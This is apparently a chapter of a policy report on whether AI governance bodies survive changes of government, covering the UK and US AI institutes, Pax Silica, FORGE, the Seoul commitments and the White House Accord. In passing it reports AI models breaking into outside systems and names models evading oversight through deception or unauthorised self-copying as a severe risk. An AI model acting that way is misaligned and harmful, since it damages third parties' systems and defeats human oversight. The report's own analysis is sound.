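The British institute began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. He announced the institute at Bletchley that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

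Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute after the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This narrowed the institute's work but kept the concern that had led Sunak to found it. Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed it, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and cited the International AI Safety Report in support.

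Andy Burnham has also kept the institute, and in October 2026 his government promised it an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package as a way to bring AI's opportunities to "every postcode" and protect the country from threats. Like Kyle before them, Burnham's ministers have made the institute part of a plan for economic growth.

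The institute has kept some of its people as well as its budget. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and Starmer's adviser on AI, stepped back in September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was one of the institute's two directors. He and Nate Burnikell sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham was the third prime minister in the institute's three years.

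Ministers have had good reasons to keep the institute. Cavanaugh and Singer write that it was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and that an industry employing more than 12,500 people to check AI systems has grown up around it. Closing it would reduce a government's influence abroad and lead to job losses at home. After the institute showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from its work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that she meant countries such as France, Germany and Canada.

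That influence depends on the companies, though. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Burnham faced questions about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Even if a government protects its agency from budget cuts, a private company can make the agency less useful by withholding its models.

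### The US centre

The US institute has changed its name twice under Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

The American centre's remit has changed more than the British institute's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But it must also assess Chinese and other rival systems, help secure American "dominance" of international standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad. Its officials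 attend the network's meetings with the EU's AI Office, which enforces the kind of rules they are supposed to resist.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the first renaming more favourably, as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had feared a worse outcome.

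The centre's partnership with Scale AI supports MacKenzie's view. They announced it in February 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute, and Scale released the first result, a test called DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and government officials chose the subject. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. This is safety research, though not labelled as such, and it continued through two renamings and three changes of leadership. But it is only one project, and a company with an interest in government contracts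 did much of the work and published the result.

### Prudent adaptation or a hollow purpose?

| | Before San Diego | Since San Diego |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Ten | The same ten |
| Leading member | United States, as chair | Britain, as coordinator |
| Subjects | AI-generated content, risk assessment, joint tests of models and agents | How to run and report automated tests, with agents to follow |
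| Main results | Three joint tests, a statement on risk assessment | A list of agreed points, a best practice document, papers by members |
| Stated aim | Understanding and reducing AI risks | Comparable measurement and trust in AI |

Those who think the renaming was prudent can point to everything in the table that stayed the same. The network dropped a word that its most powerful member disliked and kept that member, its draft guidance and its experts. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the civil society project CADE, describes the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods. The same rules for separating tuning questions from final ones apply to a test of legal knowledge and a test of bomb-making. If governments become more worried about AI, their institutes will already know how to check each other's results.

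The argument that the members' work together has lost its purpose rests on what they now avoid. In San Francisco they agreed on principles for assessing risk, but a year later they could not agree that a test should start from a risk. The guidance also omits tests of what a model tends to do when nobody is giving it instructions, which are the tests closest to the fear that brought governments to Bletchley. Testing what a model can do does not reveal this. Neither of the accounts that the British institute published in 2026 mentions a new joint test. Joint tests oblige members to show each other their results, including any that embarrass a company at home, whereas members can agree on a handbook without testing anything.

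The evidence favours the first reading on skills and contacts, and the second on the network's aims. The members may have chosen automated tests only because, as the guidance explains, beginners start there. The promised work on agents will be a better indication, since the most worrying behaviour now appears in agents and the members have already tested them jointly once.

### How a member can withdraw without leaving

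Neither the Seoul statement nor the network's later announcements set a minimum budget or number of staff for a member's agency. A government that has lost interest can therefore cut its agency's funding and staff and remain one of the ten members. Its partners would get slower replies and see fewer experts at meetings, but there would be no withdrawal to protest.

By November 2026 the US centre had several of the symptoms. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and was still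 doing both jobs in November.

The centre had also largely stopped publishing its findings. In a letter released in June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, raised reports that it had received an order to stop publishing. Its website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so the halt may apply mainly to American models. Even a partial halt matters to the network, because the other members cannot check a method against results they have not seen.

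The administration's budget request, however, suggests that it does not want to deprive the centre of funds. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gives the centre's current funding as $11.0 million and the request for 2027 as $28.0 million, about two and a half times as much. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

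Trump's officials seem instead to want the centre closer to them. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News found critics who feared that politics could alter or suppress the centre's findings, and others who thought the move might bring it more attention and money. Both could be right. For the network, the move weakens the condition that Keohane and Nye identified, because officials who report to the president's advisers have less room to deal with foreign colleagues on their own.

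The network could probably survive with a passive American member, as it ran two joint tests in 2025 with no named American participants. Britain is closer to essential. It coordinates the network and led or helped to lead two of the three joint tests, and its institute has by far the larger budget of the two main agencies. Both the institute and the Safety Report depend on British ministers' spending decisions.

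Some members of Congress want firmer protection for the US centre. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre, which therefore has defenders that the Trade and Technology Council never had. Under such a law, a future president could not abolish the centre without Congress. But Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and the president's appointees would still decide what the staff test, what they publish and whether they attend the network's next meeting.

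## Replacing a predecessor's body with one's own

The network of AI institutes changed its name in December 2025 and kept all ten members. Some governments go further and found a new body to take over the subject of an older one, usually under a name of their own. Trump's second administration has done this with two bodies that began under Biden, a technology partnership with India and a group on critical minerals. It also founded Pax Silica, a group that works on the supply chains behind AI.

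### What a new body offers its founder

A president who revives a predecessor's forum has to share the credit for whatever it achieves. The Pax Silica declaration that the first governments signed in December 2025, as reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, recalls "President Donald J. Trump's call" for a new kind of economic diplomacy. A Democratic president would find that awkward to build on. The sentence may be easy to drop, however, because the Government of Lithuania's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* goes from the opening line to supply chains without mentioning Trump in between.

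Founding a new body also lets a government choose whom to invite, whereas pushing a member out of an inherited one starts a quarrel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica's members as chosen largely for what each can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and large state investment funds. The Emirates, India and Singapore had objected to Biden's export rules of January 2025, which kept them at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. Trump's administration withdrew the rules, and all three joined Pax Silica.

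A new name also makes it easier to drop subjects. In June 2024, Indian and US officials dealt with critical minerals as part of a "clean energy" partnership. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser lists minerals and energy among the successor body's subjects but omits the word "clean".

### Telling a replacement from a stall

The low death rate that Vabulas and Snidal report for informal bodies depends partly on distinguishing bodies that were replaced from those that stalled. An analyst can compare the old and new bodies' members, the people doing the work and the subjects they discuss, and check whether projects begun under the old name continue. Shared subjects are the weakest evidence of replacement, because any US government has to deal with chips and minerals. A continuing project is much stronger evidence, because somebody had to hand it over.

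The US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) began in January 2023 under the two countries' national security advisers. Biden's adviser, Jake Sullivan, met his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, in New Delhi two weeks before leaving office. On 13 February 2025, after Trump's first meeting with Narendra Modi of his second term, the two governments announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it "essentially a rebranded iCET", and *TRUST replaces iCET* (Jha, 2025) found that governments, universities and companies had the same roles in both.

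The Indian science adviser's office calls TRUST the "evolved form" of iCET and says it keeps chips, AI and quantum technology and expands into minerals, biotechnology, energy and space. The two governments' fact sheet from June 2024 already had sections on space, biotechnology and minerals, so much of this expansion is not new. The clearest addition is a plan to speed up construction of American AI infrastructure in India.

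The two governments also kept INDUS-X, a defence innovation programme from the Biden years, and launched a separate programme modelled on it, INDUS Innovation. Many of the same people stayed involved, and Doval was still India's national security adviser. Another Carnegie Endowment article (2025) records five closed or semi-official meetings on TRUST in March and April 2025, where most participants already knew the subject from iCET.

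By October 2026, Lalwani (2026, *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger*) judged the foundations of the partnership sturdy despite public disputes over trade and immigration. This assessment covers the whole relationship and gives little evidence of how much TRUST itself has done since its first months.

The Biden administration founded the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 to build supply chains that depend less on China. On 4 February 2026, at a meeting with 55 foreign delegations in Washington, Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched its successor, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE). Resources for the Future's *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026) puts the old partnership's membership at 14 countries and the EU. *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy*, from the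 Washington think tank CSIS, counts 17 members and reports that all of them accepted FORGE's wider mandate.

FORGE's partners are meant to coordinate on policy and prices as well as on individual mines and refineries. Vice President JD Vance proposed a trade zone in which members would set a reference price for each stage of production and use adjustable tariffs to stop imports from undercutting it. In July the partners set up one working group on investment in projects and another on policy. Nobody has settled how a price floor would work or who would enforce it.

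South Korea chaired both the old partnership and, until June, the new forum, FORGE. The United States then took over, according to IANS's *US takes over from S. Korea as chair of 'FORGE'* (2026). Because the two bodies had overlapping members and shared a chair, this was a replacement rather than a stall, although it is unclear how many of the old partnership's projects FORGE took on.

Democrats also drop their predecessors' projects, as Biden's State Department did with the Clean Network. Keith Krach, an under secretary of state in Trump's first administration, ran the initiative in 2020 to persuade other countries to keep Huawei and other Chinese suppliers out of their phone networks, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of that year, the State Department counted more than fifty countries in it.

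Much of the policy survived anyway. In November 2021 Biden signed a law that stops US regulators from approving new equipment from Huawei. The following April his administration and about sixty partners issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which includes a pledge to use trustworthy network suppliers. But the declaration deals mainly with openness and rights online, and Biden's officials did not present it as a renamed Clean Network.

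| Old body | Members | People | Subjects | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iCET | The same two governments | Many of the same officials, companies and think tanks | Nearly the same, plus American AI infrastructure | Renamed as TRUST |
| Minerals Security Partnership | Reportedly all stayed | South Korea chaired both bodies | Minerals projects, plus prices | Replaced by FORGE |
| Clean Network | No formal successor to join | Krach left office | Limits on Chinese equipment, in US law | Lapsed |

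Presidents sometimes keep what they inherit, as Biden did with the Quad. All three bodies in the table had little authority of their own. Debre and Dijkstra also found this to be typical of the formal organisations that governments replace.

### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Helberg said that US opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". The group covers energy, minerals, chip manufacturing, data centres and networks together. Earlier US governments had handled these subjects separately, and some countries were preferred partners on one and second-class partners on another.

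The group had eleven national signatories by the spring of 2026 and 24 after a second summit in Washington on 25 June. Ten of the 24, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, signed around the time of that summit, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

Pax Silica took over some of the Trade and Technology Council's subjects, such as chip supplies. The EU had helped design the council and co-chaired it, but it joined Pax Silica six months after the launch by signing a text that other governments had already agreed.

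Signatories have now endorsed three texts.

| Text | Signatories | Main commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration, from December 2025 | 24 by late June 2026 | Cooperation on reliable supply chains for AI |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour growth and investment in AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Joint protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure |

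The most demanding text has the fewest signatories, though it is also the newest. According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Helberg presented the June text as a statement that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that two months later the State Department had a letter ready that would tell the text's 35 signatories to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese one.

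### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility and to enforce their own rules on it more strictly. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out the two categories they want to protect.

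Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that would give a hostile government a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if it acquired them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories have no common list of controlled goods and no binding export regime, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("US and nine other countries sign AI supply chain security declaration, EU prepares to follow").

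The signatories proposed five working groups, covering policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important parts of the economy, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Pax Silica has published no timetable for them, whereas ministers expected results from the Trade and Technology Council's groups about every six months.

Pax Silica's funding is less certain than the State Department's announcements suggest. In March 2026 the department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund and would work with Congress on it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a small news site's review of official records, could not establish how much of this money had been appropriated or spent.

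A second project, the "Silicon Highway", is meant to check and speed up shipments of sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million and gave applicants eight days, from 12 to 20 August. The public listing showed total programme funding of $0, which may be a clerical error. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient, though it cautions that its search could have missed one. Some partners may pay sooner, since at least three have promised money from their state investment funds.

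### The European objections

Three days before the San Francisco meeting, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to risks to their regulatory autonomy. None of them signed on the day of the meeting. The *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to follow within days, but it is unclear whether they did.

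The complaint about definitions has merit. Greece belongs to Pax Silica, and the Chinese shipping company Cosco controls the port authority at Piraeus, the country's largest port. If the Greek government signed a promise to protect ports from "undue" control, it would be unclear whether it had to do anything about Cosco. With no common list, each government could decide for itself. That makes the text easy to sign, but it also lets the US government argue later that a partner has broken its word.

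The dispute over the word "superintelligence" is easier to solve. Most Europeans understand it to mean a system far more capable than people, not AI in general, and a footnote like the one in the Quad leaders' Manila text could settle it.

Regulatory autonomy is harder, because the US government has tied steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. European governments could reasonably suspect that the US would also use a working group on "pro-innovation" policy to demand those changes. France had already attacked the initiative in June as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that relays a Euronews report. In the same report, the Commission confirmed that the founding declaration was not legally binding. The EU therefore keeps its legal power to regulate,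 and the objection is about political pressure.

### What would protect it in 2029

The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029, 26 months after the San Francisco meeting, and no law would oblige that president to continue Pax Silica. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers it, but the request is in explanatory material and may never become a legal requirement. FORGE is closer to legal protection. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would write US participation in FORGE into law and have a State Department office coordinate support for minerals projects abroad. A president could still neglect FORGE under such a law, but members of Congress who voted for it might object.

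Pax Silica has no permanent secretariat, which Helberg presented as a strength in June when he called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". It depends heavily on Helberg, who launched it and convened the San Francisco meeting. Krach held the same State Department post when he ran the Clean Network, which did not outlast his tenure. The US government has hosted all three of Pax Silica's main meetings, so no other member has practice running it.

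Pax Silica's subject gives it better protection against a change of government. Both American parties want less dependence on China for chips and minerals, and Mattes's forecast of continuity on China has mostly held. A Democratic president might still want different terms. According to the Atlantic Council, Pax Silica's founders are less interested than Biden's officials were in limiting the most advanced AI to a few countries. Restoring those limits would mean telling India and the Gulf states that they were second-tier partners again.

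Contracts could help too, as they probably did with AUKUS. A cargo system in Panama or an industrial hub in the Philippines would have owners, employees and a host government with an interest in keeping it going. Neither project is secure yet. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people protested in the Philippines in November against the planned hub, which would cover about 3,000 football fields. Filipinos elect a new president in May 2028, so the hub could lose its sponsor in Manila before Pax Silica loses its sponsor in Washington.

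If Democrats win in 2028, the most likely outcome is probably that the supply chain work continues but the Pax Silica name is dropped. This guess is based on few precedents, mainly the Clean Network and Trump's treatment of the bodies set up under Biden. Pax Silica also has more members with money at stake than the Clean Network did.

### Is it worth starting again?

Replacing a predecessor's body takes time out of every presidential term. FORGE's partners set up their working groups in July 2026, 18 months after Trump took office. Pax Silica's groups were still proposals almost 22 months into his term. If every president started again at Pax Silica's pace, working groups could operate for at most 26 months of each 48-month term. TRUST took only 24 days because the two governments made so few changes.

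The delay matters less if the old body keeps working until the new one is ready. After Pax Silica launched, NE Global reported that the Minerals Security Partnership was still active and expanding, so minerals officials had somewhere to meet until FORGE took over. Members of the Clean Network had nowhere similar to meet after it lapsed.

Partners also have to negotiate the same points again. In the Trade and Technology Council, the EU and the United States had agreed on regulatory autonomy and a list of AI terms. In November 2026, European governments were again worried about their autonomy and were disputing the name of the technology.

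Some partners hedge. The Netherlands attended the first Pax Silica summit but did not sign until June 2026. Five days before the San Francisco meeting, its government published the text of another agreement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), whose signatories reaffirm a common responsibility for advanced AI. Joining both is sensible for a middle-sized country, but a country that does so has less reason to assign its best officials to either.

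Hedging does the most harm when members have to give something up. Resources for the Future makes this point about FORGE's price floors, since each member could gain by quietly undercutting the others. Suppose that keeping to the agreed price earns a country 3 units a year. Undercutting earns it 9 in the first year, but the agreement then collapses and it earns 1 a year. The country gains 6 units in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so keeping to the price is better only if it expects the agreement to last more than three further years.

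With a little over two years of Trump's term left, a country that is sure the next president will abandon FORGE does better to cheat now. If it sees an even chance that the next president will keep FORGE for a full four-year term, that adds about two years on average, for about four in all, and the country does better to keep to the price. The numbers are invented, and real penalties or monitoring would change them, but the example shows how a habit of replacing bodies can weaken the current one before any election.

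The main benefit of replacement is that the new body has a sponsor who wants it to work. Rubio launched FORGE and Vance argued for its price floors, whereas the Trade and Technology Council had no such sponsor in their administration. But one department's support does not commit the whole government. After FORGE's launch, the US Trade Representative agreed separate minerals plans with the EU and then Japan, and neither plan mentions FORGE.

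Whether replacement is worthwhile therefore depends on what the new government would otherwise have done. A successor is clearly better than a body that officials ignore, even if partners have to renegotiate most of it. Replacing a body that still works, as the minerals partnership did, is harder to justify. In that case the disruption was modest because the members stayed and South Korea kept the chair. The wider membership may justify that disruption if the members can agree on prices.

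Japan and Australia have continued to cooperate on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, without a forum like FORGE. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz set up a joint venture to invest in Lynas, an Australian mining company. Since then the governing party has changed once in Japan and twice in Australia. In March 2026 the venture and Lynas revised their supply agreement, adding a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for two of the metals and reserving three quarters of Lynas's heavy rare earth oxides for Japanese industry.

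## What this means for AI safety commitments meant to last

Japan would keep the rare earths it has already received through its venture with Lynas even if either government pulled out. By contrast, a promise to limit the training of AI models is a long-horizon commitment, meaning that it is useful only if governments keep it through several changes of government. If two governments hold their companies back for five years and one lifts its limits in the sixth, the other has given up five years of work and may be no safer.

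### Promises that pay at once and promises that pay late

Some AI safety promises leave something behind when a body stalls, and others leave almost nothing.

| Promise | Gain in the first year | What remains if it stops after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint tests of models | Results for models already in use | All the published results |
| Common test methods | Scores that two institutes can compare | Methods that slowly go out of date |
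| Incident reporting | Warnings about particular failures | An incomplete record |
| Inspection of data centres | A first count of chips | A count that is soon wrong |
| Shared risk thresholds | Little, unless a model is already close to one | Nothing that binds anyone |
| Limits on training | Little | Possibly a worse position than before |

Developers can still use the results of the ten-language test that Singapore led, even if the network of institutes never meets again. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer has to stop or add protection, for example when a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Agreeing on a threshold requires little sacrifice while models are far below it. The agreement only matters once a model reaches the threshold, and different ministers may be in office by then.

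Inspection depends on an unbroken record, because a government can move its chips while inspectors are away. If they stay away for two years, they have to start counting again when they return. Limits on training may be the most dangerous promise to abandon halfway, because developers would by then have better chips and could immediately train a much larger model. The jump in ability might be bigger than if nobody had agreed on a limit.

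Incident reporting has both immediate and long-term benefits. A warning that a model broke into another company's systems is useful the same day, but patterns across incidents take years to appear. Companies will report embarrassing failures only if they trust the next minister to handle the reports as carefully as the current one does.

Doubt that a long-term commitment will last also weakens it while it is still in force. A government that expects a limit on AI training to end in three years has a reason to stockpile chips now, just as a FORGE member that expects the forum to lapse has a reason to undercut the agreed price.

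### A model of survival

A simple formula shows how quickly the risk builds up:

chance of survival = exp(−k × r × s × T)

Here k is the number of essential members, each of which can stall the body alone, r is the number of changes of government per year in each of them, s is the chance that any one change stalls the body, and T is the number of years the promise has to last. The product krs is the yearly rate of changes that stall the body. If that rate is constant and the changes are independent, the chance of getting through T years without a stall is the exponential above. This is Nyarko's survival analysis with a constant baseline hazard.

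Suppose two governments agree to inspect each other's largest data centres for 15 years. In this invented example, each country changes government once every five years on average (r = 0.2), and three in ten changes stall the agreement (s = 0.3). The chance that the agreement lasts the full 15 years without stalling is exp(−2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 15) = exp(−1.8), or about 17%. If a better design cuts s to 0.1, the chance rises to exp(−0.6), or about 55%.

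| Essential members | Survival over 15 years, s = 0.3 | Survival over 15 years, s = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 74% |
| 2 | 17% | 55% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% |

For the two-member agreement to have an 80% chance of lasting, s would have to be below 4%. This is a demanding standard, because fewer than one change of government in 25 could stall the agreement.

The value of r is at least realistic. The United States has changed president five times since January 2001, or 0.19 times a year. Britain has had eight new prime ministers in the same period, or 0.31 a year, but only two changes of governing party, or 0.08 a year. Which count to use depends on whether the partners worry about a new leader or a new governing party, and s should be lower when the same party stays in power. Nobody has good data on s for technology bodies.

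The formula treats changes of government as random, so the number in 15 years varies around an average of six. With exactly six changes, the chance of survival would be 0.7⁶, or 12%. Elections are scheduled, so the chance for these inputs probably lies between 12% and 17%.

The formula also assumes that changes of government are independent, but elections are often linked. If voters in both countries turn against their governments in the same recession, and the new governments think alike, the agreement faces fewer separate risks and its chance of survival rises towards the one-member figure. Links between bodies, however, lower the chance that at least one survives. If four bodies each have a 55% chance and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 96%. If all four depend on the same president's decision, as they did in January 2025, it could be as low as 55%.

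The 17% figure also leaves out revival. If a stalled agreement could start again, as the Quad did after ten years, and had a 10% chance of doing so each year, the chance that an agreement is active in year 15 would rise from 17% to about 47%. Revival helps joint tests, which can resume where they stopped, but it helps inspection less, because the chance of 15 years without a gap is still 17%.

The formula also counts a body as either working or stalled, so it cannot show gradual decline, such as safety's shrinking role at the AI summits. Some bodies run into trouble without a change of government, as GPAI did. An extra risk of 2% a year from other causes would cut the 17% to 12%.

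The formula leaves out so much that it is more useful for comparing designs than for prediction. Nobody can do much about r, but governments can reduce the number of essential members, make a stall less likely, or make promises that take less time to keep.

### The companies' promises at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most advanced general-purpose models. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explained how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

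The companies can also change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes publicly. No government has a role in approving these changes.

Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve published policies. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

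The published frameworks are uneven as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from long-established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. They are more concerned that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

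Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone further than most. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). One executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which includes regular risk reports, external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

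Anthropic followed the procedure agreed in Seoul by publishing its reasons, even as it gave up a promise much like the strictest one made there. No change of government was involved. Fear of rivals will lead a company to weaken its own rules under any government, and only a rule that also covers the rivals removes that fear.

### The governments' promise at Seoul

Ministers also made a promise about thresholds in a statement that 27 countries and the EU signed on 22 May 2024, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which an AI system's risks would be severe without protections, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit in February 2025. They named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help people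 outside any government to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission.

The proposals did not arrive on time. In January 2025, weeks before the deadline, the Future Society, a nonprofit, was still asking governments at the Paris summit for concrete thresholds in a consultation report, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published an authoritative, generally accepted set. Existing thresholds were still mostly qualitative by September 2026, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). For example, it describes "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model gives someone making a biological weapon, as too vague to enforce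 consistently.

The ministers' statement has the same weakness, because it refers to models that could "meaningfully assist" weapon makers. An enforceable version would need numbers. In a hypothetical version, a model might cross the threshold if it raises an untrained person's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5% to 20%. Two institutes could then run the same trial to test whether a model crosses the threshold, although such trials are slow and expensive.

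The change of president in Washington three weeks before the deadline probably made agreement in Paris less likely, but the ministers had also not made anyone responsible for setting thresholds. France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all signed the statement, so every host since Seoul, and every host announced so far, has promised to help set them. Swiss officials could put thresholds on the Geneva agenda in June 2027 and point to their own minister's signature.

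### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord followed a run of safety failures in which OpenAI models broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It asks companies to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop a model from hacking. Outside evaluators and an independent board committee are to check the results. Trump called these commitments "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement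 mechanism and described the Accord as a stopgap, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress cannot agree on any.

The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December will have kept its promise even if the audit takes years.

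The Accord is firmer on auditing than the Seoul text, in which companies promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". But the points Duball describes include no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

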